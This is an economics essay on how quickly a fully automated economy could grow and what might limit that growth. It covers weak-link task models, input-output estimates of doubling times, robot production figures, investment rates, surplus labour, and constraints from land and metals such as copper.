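Workers in Lewis's model earn a constant wage until the turning point. People in the robot economy also earn a constant wage, but it can be lower than it was before robots arrived. In the example, it falls from $5,000 a year to $2,500, because an owner can get the same work from a $10,000 robot that has to earn 25% a year. Wages fall from half of all income to about 2% after forty years.

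Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once investment has equipped the larger workforce. Robots can lower wages more than immigration does because money spent on robots can't be spent on equipment for people. But if robots are imperfect substitutes for people, wages can rise along with output even as labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

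Owners also have to keep investing. If the country in the example invested its original 20% of output, growth would fade toward zero even with $10,000 robots. Lewis recounts that Malthus asked why capitalists would keep producing capital just to produce more capital. Ricardo answered that they would consume whatever they did not want to invest. If robot owners did the same, everything produced would still be sold, but growth would be slower.

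According to Binder, people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out capital, because additional factories would have no workers. Robots would remove that reason for investing so little. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than wage earners. This suggests that automation would raise saving, as growing profits do in Lewis's model. But they also discuss models in which much of the capital belongs to retired people, who have less reason to save.

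### Growth from inputs that need not stop

After the initial jump, a growth accountant would find no TFP growth in this economy, much as Young found almost none in Singapore. In the first year, capital, including robots, grows 7.5% and receives 80% of income, so it accounts for all 6.0 percentage points of growth.

Krugman's reasons for expecting Singapore to slow down would not apply, though. The limits on employment and schooling do not limit the number of robots. The investment share does not have to keep rising either, because the capital-output ratio settles at 4 instead of climbing as it did in Singapore. Investing 40% of output therefore supports 5% growth indefinitely. Input-driven growth has to stop only if some necessary input stays fixed.

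Land is one such input. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which land receives 5% of income, so doubling all machines and robots raises output by 93%. After ten doublings, capital would be about a thousand times larger and output per unit of capital 29% lower. Annual capital growth would have fallen from 5% to about 2%, and without technical progress it would end after about twenty doublings. These results depend on capital being able to partly make up for scarce land. A mineral or energy source that nothing could replace would stop growth sooner.

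Hanson allowed for a much larger drag. The inputs that can grow have a combined weight of 77% in his model, as if a fixed input made up the other 23%. Machine workers still raised the growth of world output from 4.3% a year to 45%, cutting its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. But Hanson assumed that the price of computers halves every two years. With a constant price, his formula gives growth of 2.9% a year without machine workers and 4.3% with them. Most of the acceleration in his results therefore comes from computers getting cheaper rather than from the ability to manufacture workers.

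### What if some tasks still need people?

So far, robots have been able to do every task. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control it needs to operate machinery. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s and have performed surgery by remote control, so machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them. But Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only when a person could not be present, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than working by hand.

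If people remain necessary for some tasks, human labor becomes the fixed input. How much this slows growth depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In Hanson's model this is fairly easy, and world output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18 when jobs that only people can do still account for 5% of income.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume it is much harder. In their model, production requires a fixed set of tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Every task is then a "weak link", and no amount of the others can fully replace it. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

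(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. For tasks that make up half of all costs, output would rise by only 35%. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%.

The history of computers gives some support for a low elasticity of substitution. In an earlier version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti note that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power became far more abundant. If computing had been a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen.

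Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. Most TFP growth came from putting these fast-improving machines to work on more tasks. If machines had improved just as fast but taken over no new tasks after 1950, 87% of that growth would have been lost, because a machine that keeps improving at one task makes that task cheaper, so each further improvement saves less.

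The weakest part of these estimates is the share of tasks done by machines, which Jones and Tonetti obtained by asking ChatGPT to classify lists of tasks. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, machines may have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people. The 87% figure also varies with the elasticity, from 57% of TFP growth at an elasticity of 0.1 to more than 100% at 0.5.

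### Two projections

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and more automation. They simulate one future in which machines improve as they have in private business, and another in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in productivity growth | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
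| Growth of income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so the model must break down before then. It includes no land or minerals that could slow growth.

The slow projection has changed little between versions. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and projected income 19% above trend after forty years, compared with 13% in the March version. The fast projection has changed more. In newer simulations in Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13% a year, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates to 2040.

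Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because by about 2030 general-purpose robots should be able to do all the work that growth requires. The elasticity would then stop mattering, since human labor would not be among the remaining weak links. Jones and Tonetti's model has the same implication, because its output is proportional to capital when machines can do every task, as in Trammell and Korinek's model. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when machines will take over the last tasks.

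If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the average since 1950, people's share of tasks would take almost 80 years to fall from 19% to 5%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take about 32 years. Bayesian Investor objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect what AI can now learn to do. This is a good reason to doubt that automation will be this slow. The 2030 date is also uncertain, because it assumes that progress on physical tasks will follow the same pattern as AI's progress on cognitive tasks.

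*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) suggests adding to the model "digital workers" that firms could accumulate as they do machines. This would make little difference by itself, because capital in the model can already do any task at which it is productive enough. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they were better than other machines at the last human tasks. Coey's other main objection, which is stronger, is that inventions in the model improve machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas real firms would have a strong incentive to work on whichever task was limiting their output.

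### One task in twenty

Binder does not think a few tasks that still need humans would hold back growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

Suppose 1,000 people are divided equally among twenty tasks, with 50 on each. If robots take over nineteen of the tasks, the 950 people who did them can move to the last one, raising its workforce from 50 to 1,000. If the robots also expand the other nineteen tasks twentyfold, total output can rise twentyfold.

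Jones and Tonetti discuss the same case, in which machines can never do 5% of tasks, or one in twenty, and calculate that infinite automation of the rest would raise output only 3.6-fold. Their figure is lower than Binder's mostly because they keep the number of people on the remaining tasks unchanged. If all the displaced workers moved to those tasks, output in the same model would rise about 72-fold, because unlimited amounts of the other nineteen tasks would partly make up for the scarce one. Binder's figure is cautious in this respect, since twentyfold is the limit if production needs all twenty tasks in fixed proportions.

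The movement of workers matters just as much for the small gains economists have projected from AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of all inputs, and raises output by 19%. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives the same 19% if cognitive work is one-third of the economy and the elasticity is 0.3. But if the displaced workers moved into the other human jobs, doubling that workforce, output would rise by 48%. If the machines in the rest of the economy could also multiply without limit, output would rise 3.2-fold.

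In Lewis's terms, the 950 displaced people are surplus labor. Once they have all moved to the last task, human wages rise and growth slows. Binder's argument therefore implies that human labor still limits growth, but later.

How far it postpones that limit depends on what the displaced workers can do. If they were only half as productive at the last task as the people already doing it, output could rise about tenfold instead of twentyfold. Some of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or caring for a confused patient at night, take training or patience that many displaced workers would lack. The gain also depends on how many tasks machines already do. If they already do 81% of tasks and people keep 5% of the total, the number of today's workers per remaining task can rise only about fourfold.

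Binder replies that many of these tasks do not matter to an economy that mostly builds machines, because it can expand even if robots cannot look after children. That is reasonable for physical output, which Binder measures. Jones and Tonetti project income, which includes the services people buy, so the number of machines could grow very fast while income grows much more slowly.

Binder also expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. Twentyfold growth takes a little over four doublings. If output doubled every year, as Binder estimates it could, engineers would have just over four years to automate those tasks, compared with about sixty years at 5% annual growth.

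## How fast could a robot workforce be built?

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, but nearly a third of these only replaced retired ones. China took 59% of the new robots. Japan installed 19% fewer than the year before, and South Korea has installed about 31,000 a year since 2019. IFR (2026) separately counted almost 250,000 professional service robots shipped in 2025, nearly half of them for transport and logistics.

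Industrial robots can't be counted one for one as workers, because most are arms fixed in place that repeat a programmed movement, such as welding a seam. An arm may weld faster than several people, but it can't fetch a missing part or do a different job in the afternoon. The 5 million figure is therefore a better measure of the robot industry's size than of how much labor robots supply.

Humanoid robots, which can in principle work in places built for people, are much rarer. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reported that the IFR counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025. Many of those went to research institutions or to companies collecting data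 to train AI. Carmakers were trying out humanoids in single digits or tens per plant.

According to another research firm, IDC, nearly 25,000 humanoids sold for about $740 million in the first half of 2026, or roughly $30,000 each (IT之家, *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台*, 2026). Shipments grew faster than revenue, so the average price fell by about a fifth in a year and now matches the price Binder assumes for a robot body. But 69% of these robots went to research, education, shows and government data-collection centers, and many were small models that could not do a factory job. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that 13% of shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, which is about 4,000 robots in six months.

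Robots' abilities are improving quickly. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a humanoid that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. If that means 96% of parts and the robot handles one a minute, it would fail about once every 25 minutes, so a person would have to stay nearby. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, which is impressive for a general-purpose model but too low for an employer to accept from a worker.

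### Counting the doublings

About 3.6 billion people work worldwide. A robot that runs 8,000 hours a year works as many hours as four people, so 900 million fully capable robots could match the world's workforce. Perhaps 50,000 humanoids exist today.

| | Industrial robots | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Number now | 5 million | About 50,000 |
| Doublings to reach 3.6 billion | 9.5 | 16 |
| Doublings to reach 900 million | 7.5 | 14 |
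| Years to reach 900 million at 9% growth a year | 60 | 114 |
| Years to reach 900 million at one doubling a year | 7.5 | 14 |

The column for industrial robots only indicates scale, since 900 million welding arms could not replace the world's workers. For humanoids, the 9% rate is far too low at present. Their number is growing about fourfold a year, which would bring it to 900 million in seven years. But new products often grow this fast while hardly anyone owns one, so the current rate is a poor guide to the next decade.

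Forecasters expect growth closer to one doubling a year. Bank of America predicts 90,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, which already looks too high, and 1.2 million in 2030. IDC predicts more than 750,000 in 2030. If the number in use kept doubling every year after 2030, it would reach 900 million around 2040.

At $30,000 each, 900 million robot bodies would cost $27 trillion, roughly a quarter of annual world output. The bodies alone are therefore affordable. It is harder to estimate how fast the economy could also build the factories, mines and power stations that make robots and give them something to work with.

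### How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

Binder's $30,000 robot may pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy can't double that fast. Each additional robot needs its own set of equipment, and somebody has to produce the steel and electricity for both.

Binder uses input–output tables to estimate how fast all industries could grow together. These tables show what each industry buys from every other, and the American ones divide the economy into 398 industries. Binder adds data on the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out. Two extra industries supply robots and computing in place of workers. The calculation assumes that AI and robots can do every job but that technology otherwise stays the same.

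If nobody consumed anything, each industry's output would have three uses:

output = materials for other industries + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

In balanced growth, all industries grow at the same rate *g*, so the new capital they need each year is *g* times the capital they have. Binder finds the highest *g* that satisfies the equation for every industry at once, and the mix of industries that can sustain it.

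In a simple two-industry example, a machine factory worth $100 makes $100 of machines a year. Its electricity comes from a power station also worth $100, and both consist entirely of machines. A tenth of this $200 of capital wears out each year. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 are additional, so capital grows 40% a year and doubles in about two years. Putting all the new machines into factories would not speed this up, because the extra factories would have no power.

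The table gives Binder's results for the American economy. The growth rates are continuously compounded, so a rate of 0.69 means one doubling a year.

| Assumptions | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, plants running their present hours | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing at Binder's central cost, present hours | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants running emergency hours | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
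| Adding building delays and costlier mining and energy | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with plants running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Adding consumption, emergency hours | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Adding consumption, every hour of the week | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

The cost of robots and computing hardly slows growth, because they are a small part of the capital. Even if both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in just over two years at present plant hours. How long plants run makes a larger difference. Robots can work through the night, but machines still need cooling and repair, so Binder expects plants to run somewhere between nonstop and "emergency" hours, the hours American manufacturers say they could run in a national emergency.

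Building delays are costly in an economy that doubles in ten months, though they hardly matter in one that grows 3% a year. In the faster economy, a factory that takes two years to build ties up money that could have more than doubled elsewhere. Binder assumes an average delay before production of six months for new structures and one month for equipment. Since builders buy materials gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and most factories take one to two years, so the assumption is optimistic but not extreme.

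Data from 18 rich countries gave similar results, so the estimate doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the United States. A bigger source of doubt is that the mix of industries would change. Machinery and metals would make up a far larger part of the economy than they do now, but the tables record only what it costs to make them at today's scale. The calculation also leaves out technological improvement after full automation, which would raise the rate.

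### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow at these rates immediately. Suppose the two-industry economy has only $50 of machine factories and $50 of power stations, and its other $100 of capital is houses and shops, which also wear out at 10% a year. It makes $50 of machines in the first year, but $20 of that output replaces worn-out capital, so only $30 adds to the total. Capital grows 15% in the first year, 18% in the second and 22% in the third. The first doubling takes almost four years instead of two, even though people consume no more than before.

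Binder modeled this transition for the United States in a second essay. Machinery and metal production could double within months, because the country makes so little of both compared with what fast growth requires. Energy is the slowest to grow of the important industries, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a great deal of capital. Binder therefore uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

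| Years until energy output reaches | Present hours, no delays | Emergency hours, no delays | Emergency hours, half-year delay, 50% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Four times | 6.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |

(The first two columns hold consumption at today's level.)

With realistic delays, the first doubling takes about four years and the second a little over two. Knocking down shopping centers to reuse their parts would save a few months at most.

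In the version without delays, the robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Twenty million robots working around the clock could do the work of 80 million people, about half the American workforce. Binder compares this with a 2025 study of the supply chains for humanoid parts by the research group Epoch AI, which found that the world could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand suddenly soared. Current forecasts for 2030 are around a tenth of that.

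Binder's timeline starts only when machines can do all the work. It excludes the years before that point, and the input–output tables can't be used to estimate how many there will be.

### An earlier estimate, in three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached similar doubling times by a simpler method in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they described as a rough research note. They noted that the number of robots in the world had most recently taken six years to double. American manufacturers' annual value added equals about half the value of their capital, so a factory could in principle pay for a copy of itself in two years. Running day and night under AI control might cut that to a year or less.

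Their other method starts with a humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. Five months is too short for a doubling time because it assumes the robot factories already exist, and building new ones in weeks would be enormously expensive. Allowing for this lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human designers and managers bring it back to about one. They expect the first real-world doublings to take a few years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled about every two years when demand for them was high.

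The agreement with Binder is weaker support than it appears, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method.

They also expect physical output to rise before capable robots arrive. In their first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. They estimate that output could rise about tenfold: twofold from better work, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs. The office workers would be surplus labor much as Lewis described it, since AI would have taken over their previous work.

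Tenfold is probably too high. The best workers are often in the best firms, so multiplying the two gaps counts part of the difference twice. The best firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice from a phone can't supply. Doubling the number of manual workers would soon run into diminishing returns unless more equipment were built for them.

In the second stage robots replace the workers, and in the third very small machines do the building. Robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Forethought expects their number to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles, and puts the shortest eventual doubling time at a few days or weeks. The evidence for this limit is that fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but unlike a robot workforce, they don't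 have to build power stations.

### Could chip production keep up?

Some critics of Binder's estimate think advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck. Chip factories take years to build and depend on extremely complex equipment, so doubling output every year could be very hard no matter how much money is available. The machines that print the most advanced chips may be especially hard to produce in larger numbers.

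Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that starting more factories early can make up for long lead times. But Binder has not studied the industry in detail and admits that one of the model's larger sectors could hide a bottleneck. Another possible answer is to use older kinds of chips, which are easier to make in quantity.

How serious this is depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that about 10^15 operations a second could match a human brain. At that rate, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data center, would replace about 130 workers. But Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If replacing a person took a hundred times more computing, the server would replace only 1.3 workers. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would take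 almost five years to earn back its cost, and by then it would probably be obsolete. In that case, computing would limit the speed of the whole expansion, at least until engineers found ways to use less of it.

### Could firms and governments keep up?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended tasks, which make up much of the work of running a business.

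Robot sales give their argument some support, because demand rather than factory capacity seems to limit sales today. Manufacturers could presumably have supplied more than the 31,000 robots a year that South Korea bought, and the IFR expects worldwide installations to grow only about 7% a year between 2026 and 2029. But most of these robots have a narrow range of uses, and demand for a machine that could do any job would be very different.

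Building a robot workforce might not require existing firms to change, because new, fully automated firms could start small and reinvest everything they earn. In a simple model, Binder calculates that investing 13% of the country's output in such firms each year would double total output in about five years. Investing 0.1% a year would double it in about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the automated firms double in size about once a year by reinvesting their earnings.

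Even a new firm needs land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and it has to get them from organizations that may not have changed at all. Binder treats such waiting as a longer building delay. The effect is roughly

*g* × e^(*g* × delay) = growth rate without delays

At emergency hours, the growth rate *g* without delays is 0.79 a year. If all new capital waited an average of three years before producing, *g* would fall to about 0.31, a doubling every 2.2 years, assuming nothing is consumed. Slow permits could therefore cut the growth rate by more than half, but they would not by themselves bring it back to 3%. An outright ban on new plants would, and that possibility can't be ruled out using an input–output table.

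### Would anyone invest that much?

Binder's estimates describe what an economy could do if it were organized to grow. The transition model even has a single planner who decides where all the capital goes. A common objection is that people would not want so much output, since nobody needs a new car every other day.

Growth at these rates would require very heavy investment. In the two rows of Binder's results that include consumption, owners reinvest 54% and 60% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital (0.32 ÷ 0.59 and 0.57 ÷ 0.95). Singapore's investment share peaked at 47%, the highest in Young's figures, but that includes replacement. If replacement took up an eighth of Singapore's output, the comparable share was about 40%. China's investment share, which also includes replacement, has exceeded 40%.

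The same division shows how fast an automated economy would grow with less investment.

| Share of net output reinvested | Doubling time, emergency hours | Doubling time, every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 years | 9 months |
| 54 to 60% (Binder's case with consumption) | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 40% (about Singapore's peak) | 2.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 20% | 5.9 years | 3.6 years |
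| 5% (roughly the United States today) | 23 years | 15 years |

An automated economy that matched Singapore's record would still double every two or three years. South Korea's capital stock, the fastest-growing in Young's figures, grew 13.7% a year and doubled in a little over five years. But if Americans kept reinvesting as little as they do now, full automation would give growth of only 3 to 5% a year. As the last row shows, slow growth could follow from a low investment rate even with full automation, so Binder's claim that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen is too strong.

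Binder thinks competition would push investment up. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.80. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first will be about twice as large after two years. Military rivals and competing firms would find that gap hard to ignore. Critics answer that this describes an arms race more than an ordinary economy. Binder concedes that no model of saving is reliable under such conditions.

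East Asia's history gives little reason to assume that high returns alone will lead to heavy investment. Singapore's heavy investment relied on forced saving. Hong Kong mostly left the decision to private firms, and investment there stayed at around a fifth of output despite high returns.

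## What runs out when the whole world expands at once?

The world as a whole has no outsiders to trade with, copy or hire, whereas East Asia's fast growers expanded inside a much larger world economy. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan together had little more than 1% of the world's people in 1990. They sold their products abroad, copied foreign methods and bought foreign machines, oil and ore. South Korea also borrowed foreign savings, and Singapore hired foreign workers.

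### Changing industries to keep up the return on capital

A trading economy can put new capital into different industries instead of giving the workers in its old ones more and more equipment. Ventura (1997), in *Growth and Interdependence*, used this to help explain how a few export-oriented economies in East Asia grew so fast.

Suppose a small country has 100 workers who can make shirts or steel. A shirt worker uses $10,000 of equipment and makes $11,000 of shirts a year. A steel worker uses $100,000 of equipment and makes $20,000 of steel. At these world prices, a firm in either industry can pay a wage of $10,000 and earn 10% on its capital.

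| Capital | Steel workers | Shirt workers | Output | Return on the added capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.9 million | 10 | 90 | $1.19 million | |
| $2.8 million | 20 | 80 | $1.28 million | 10% |
| $5.5 million | 50 | 50 | $1.55 million | 10% |
| $10 million | 100 | 0 | $2.00 million | 10% |

Capital grows more than fivefold without its return falling, because workers move to steel and nobody gets more equipment than is usual in their industry. Diminishing returns set in only once everyone works in steel, because no other industry uses more capital per worker.

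The country can do this because foreigners buy its steel and sell it shirts. If every country moved workers from shirts to steel, steel would get cheaper, shirts would get more expensive, and the return on capital would fall everywhere. Ventura (2005), in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, describes diminishing returns when countries trade like this as "global and not local". In the simplest version of that model, world output follows the Cobb-Douglas function, so if capital's share is one-third, the return on capital is inversely proportional to the two-thirds power of the world's capital stock. The table shows what happens to a 10% return when different countries double their capital.

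| Who doubles their capital | Rise in world capital | New return |
|---|---|---|
| A country with 1% of the world's capital | 1% | 9.9% |
| A country with 20% | 20% | 8.9% |
| Every country | 100% | 6.3% |

East Asia's experience fits this theory only in part. In the shirts-and-steel example, the wage never changes and capital's share of income rises from 16% to 50%. In South Korea, pay rose at least 4% a year and capital's share hardly changed, even though capital grew 3.3 percentage points a year faster than output. The return on each unit of capital must therefore have more than halved in 24 years. Ventura acknowledges that wages, and probably returns, still differ widely between countries, which would not happen if trade worked as well as the theory assumes. Moving into new industries may have slowed the fall in Korean returns, but it did not prevent it.

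South Korea and Taiwan import nearly all their oil and iron ore. During their booms they were too small to have much effect on the price, so the supply available to them was not fixed. China was large enough to raise prices, and iron ore became several times more expensive between the early 2000s and 2011, largely because of demand from Chinese steelmakers.

If the whole world expanded at once, it would have to make all its own machines. Binder's growth rates already account for this, because they describe an economy that doesn't trade. Workers and natural resources raise harder questions.

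### How many surplus workers are left?

About 26% of the world's workers, or roughly 900 million people, still farm, according to the International Labour Organization. The share is about half in sub-Saharan Africa and more than 40% in India. The organization also counts about 2.1 billion people in informal jobs, such as street selling and casual labor, which offer no legal or social protection. Most farm work is informal, so the two groups overlap, but over a billion informal workers are outside farming.

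These figures are upper limits on the number of surplus workers. A self-employed electrician may work informally and still have plenty of customers. Many farmers are too old to move, and the men in Odisha had time to spare only in some months.

Still, the reserve of farm labor is large, though shrinking. Farming employed about 40% of the world's workers in 2000, and its share has fallen by around 0.6 percentage points a year since. At that pace it would reach 3%, a typical level for a rich country, in a little under forty years. At China's pace since 2000, it would take about twenty.

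Moving most of the world's farmworkers into other jobs could raise world output by roughly 30%. Farming employs 26% of the world's workers but produces about 4% of output. The estimate assumes that farming's share of workers falls to 3%, that those who leave produce as much as the average worker outside farming does now, and that the harvest stays the same. Spread over twenty years, this one-time gain would be 1.3% a year.

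Even 30% is generous, because the average for workers outside farming includes people in rich countries, and the newcomers would need as much equipment and training as those workers have to match it. Better jobs for informal workers in towns would add something. But South Korea's output outside farming grew about elevenfold in 24 years, and moving the world's remaining farmers could not produce anything close to that worldwide.

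Population growth, which Lewis thought was the most important source of surplus labor, is also running out. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, with much of the growth until then in Africa. Until now, when wages rose in one country, employers could move to another that still had surplus labor. They will no longer be able to do so once the last country passes its turning point.

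### What a fixed input does to growth

Robots would remove the limit on labor, except for any tasks that only people can do. The supply of land would still not grow with output. Ricardo expected landlords to take a growing share of income as rent because land is limited in this way.

To see how much this matters, let M stand for all the inputs the economy can multiply, including robots, and F for one that stays fixed. If the fixed input receives a share *f* of income, and other inputs can replace it smoothly, output is

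Y = A × M^(1−*f*) × F^*f*

Dividing by M gives output per unit of the other inputs:

**Y/M = A × (F/M)^*f***

If *f* is 5% and the other inputs grow tenfold, output per unit of those inputs (Y/M) is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a fall of 11%. Output rises 8.9-fold instead of tenfold. A 3.5% improvement in technology with each doubling of the other inputs would offset this fall.

The result is much worse if other inputs are poor substitutes for the fixed one. The elasticity of substitution is 1 in the formula above, and it would be 0 if nothing could replace the fixed input. The table assumes that the fixed input initially receives 5% of income and that the economy already uses all of it.

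| Elasticity of substitution | Output after everything else grows tenfold | Fixed input's share of income by then | Highest output possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 times today's | 5% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 34% | 20 times today's |
| 0.3 | 3.5 times | 92% | 3.6 times |
| 0 | Today's | 100% | Today's |

If the elasticity of substitution between a fixed input and other inputs is below 1, output has a ceiling, and the owners of the fixed input take a growing share of income, as Ricardo feared. An input that costs very little today can therefore still stop growth if nothing can replace it. The small share of income that now goes to landowners and mining companies does not show that land and minerals will never limit growth.

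### How Britain came to depend less on land

Land once held back growth far more than it does now. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates how much it limited growth in England between 1250 and 1870, mainly from wages and population. Plagues halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. As the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

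Bouscasse and colleagues used the change in wages around the Black Death to estimate land's weight in production, *f* in the formula above, at 0.54. At that weight, doubling both workers and capital on the same land lowers output per unit of labor and capital by 31%. By 1860 the weight had fallen to 0.29, and the same doubling would have lowered output per unit by 18%.

The evidence for land's declining importance comes from rents. England's population and capital grew very fast after 1760. If land had stayed as important as before, rents should have soared, but they rose only modestly.

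The main reason was coal. Draft animals need fodder, workers need food and firewood needs forests, so most energy had come from land. England and Wales used 65 petajoules of energy in 1560 and 1,835 in 1850, when coal supplied 92% of it. Energy from all other sources grew only from 58 to 146 petajoules.

This also changes the growth accounts. English productivity appears to grow 16% a decade in the early nineteenth century if land's weight is held at its old level, but only 5% if the weight is allowed to fall. In the second case, much of the boom comes from the economy becoming less dependent on land. Bouscasse and colleagues say that whether to call this productivity or structural change depends on how detailed the model is. Future growth accountants could face the same choice with an economy that no longer depends on human labor.

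England's history shows that a fixed input can lose much of its importance without anyone finding more of it. Whether the whole world could repeat this is less certain, because Britain also imported cotton, timber and, increasingly, grain, and so used other countries' land. The change also took a century, while an automated economy could reach its limits within a decade or two. And Britain replaced land with coal, which can run out and damages the climate.

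### Metals

Ore is a less strict limit than land, because miners can move on to poorer deposits. If the ore contains half as much metal, they have to dig and crush twice as much rock per tonne of metal, which takes roughly twice the equipment. Binder's essay *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this rule to estimate how much more capital mines would need if the world economy were larger and used the same mix of materials.

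| Capital per tonne of metal, compared with today | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | Under 4, with mining of the seabed |
| Iron | At most 1.4 | At most 1.4 | At most 1.4 |
| Lithium | About 1 | About 1 | Slightly above 1 |

These increases hardly affect growth, because mining is only about 1% of output. At emergency plant hours and without building delays, the automated economy grows at 0.788 a year. That rate would fall to 0.780 if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much capital, and to 0.751 if they needed twenty times as much.

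Copper is the most worrying of the major metals. Average ore grades have fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and would be about 0.15% in an economy ten times as large. Near 0.1%, copper stops forming separate grains that a mill can pick out and is instead locked inside ordinary rock. Extracting it would then take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

The estimate for the tenfold economy is also too optimistic. People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use, so recycling can't supply much metal for growth. Ten times the present stock would require about 7 billion more tonnes. Estimates of the world's total copper resources, including undiscovered deposits, are only 5 to 6 billion tonnes, so builders would have to start using other materials before the economy grew tenfold.

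Aluminum makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust and can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of an equivalent copper one but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminum. Motors wound with it are roughly 1.3 times as large. So the elasticity of substitution for copper is probably high enough that scarcity would make equipment bulkier without limiting output.

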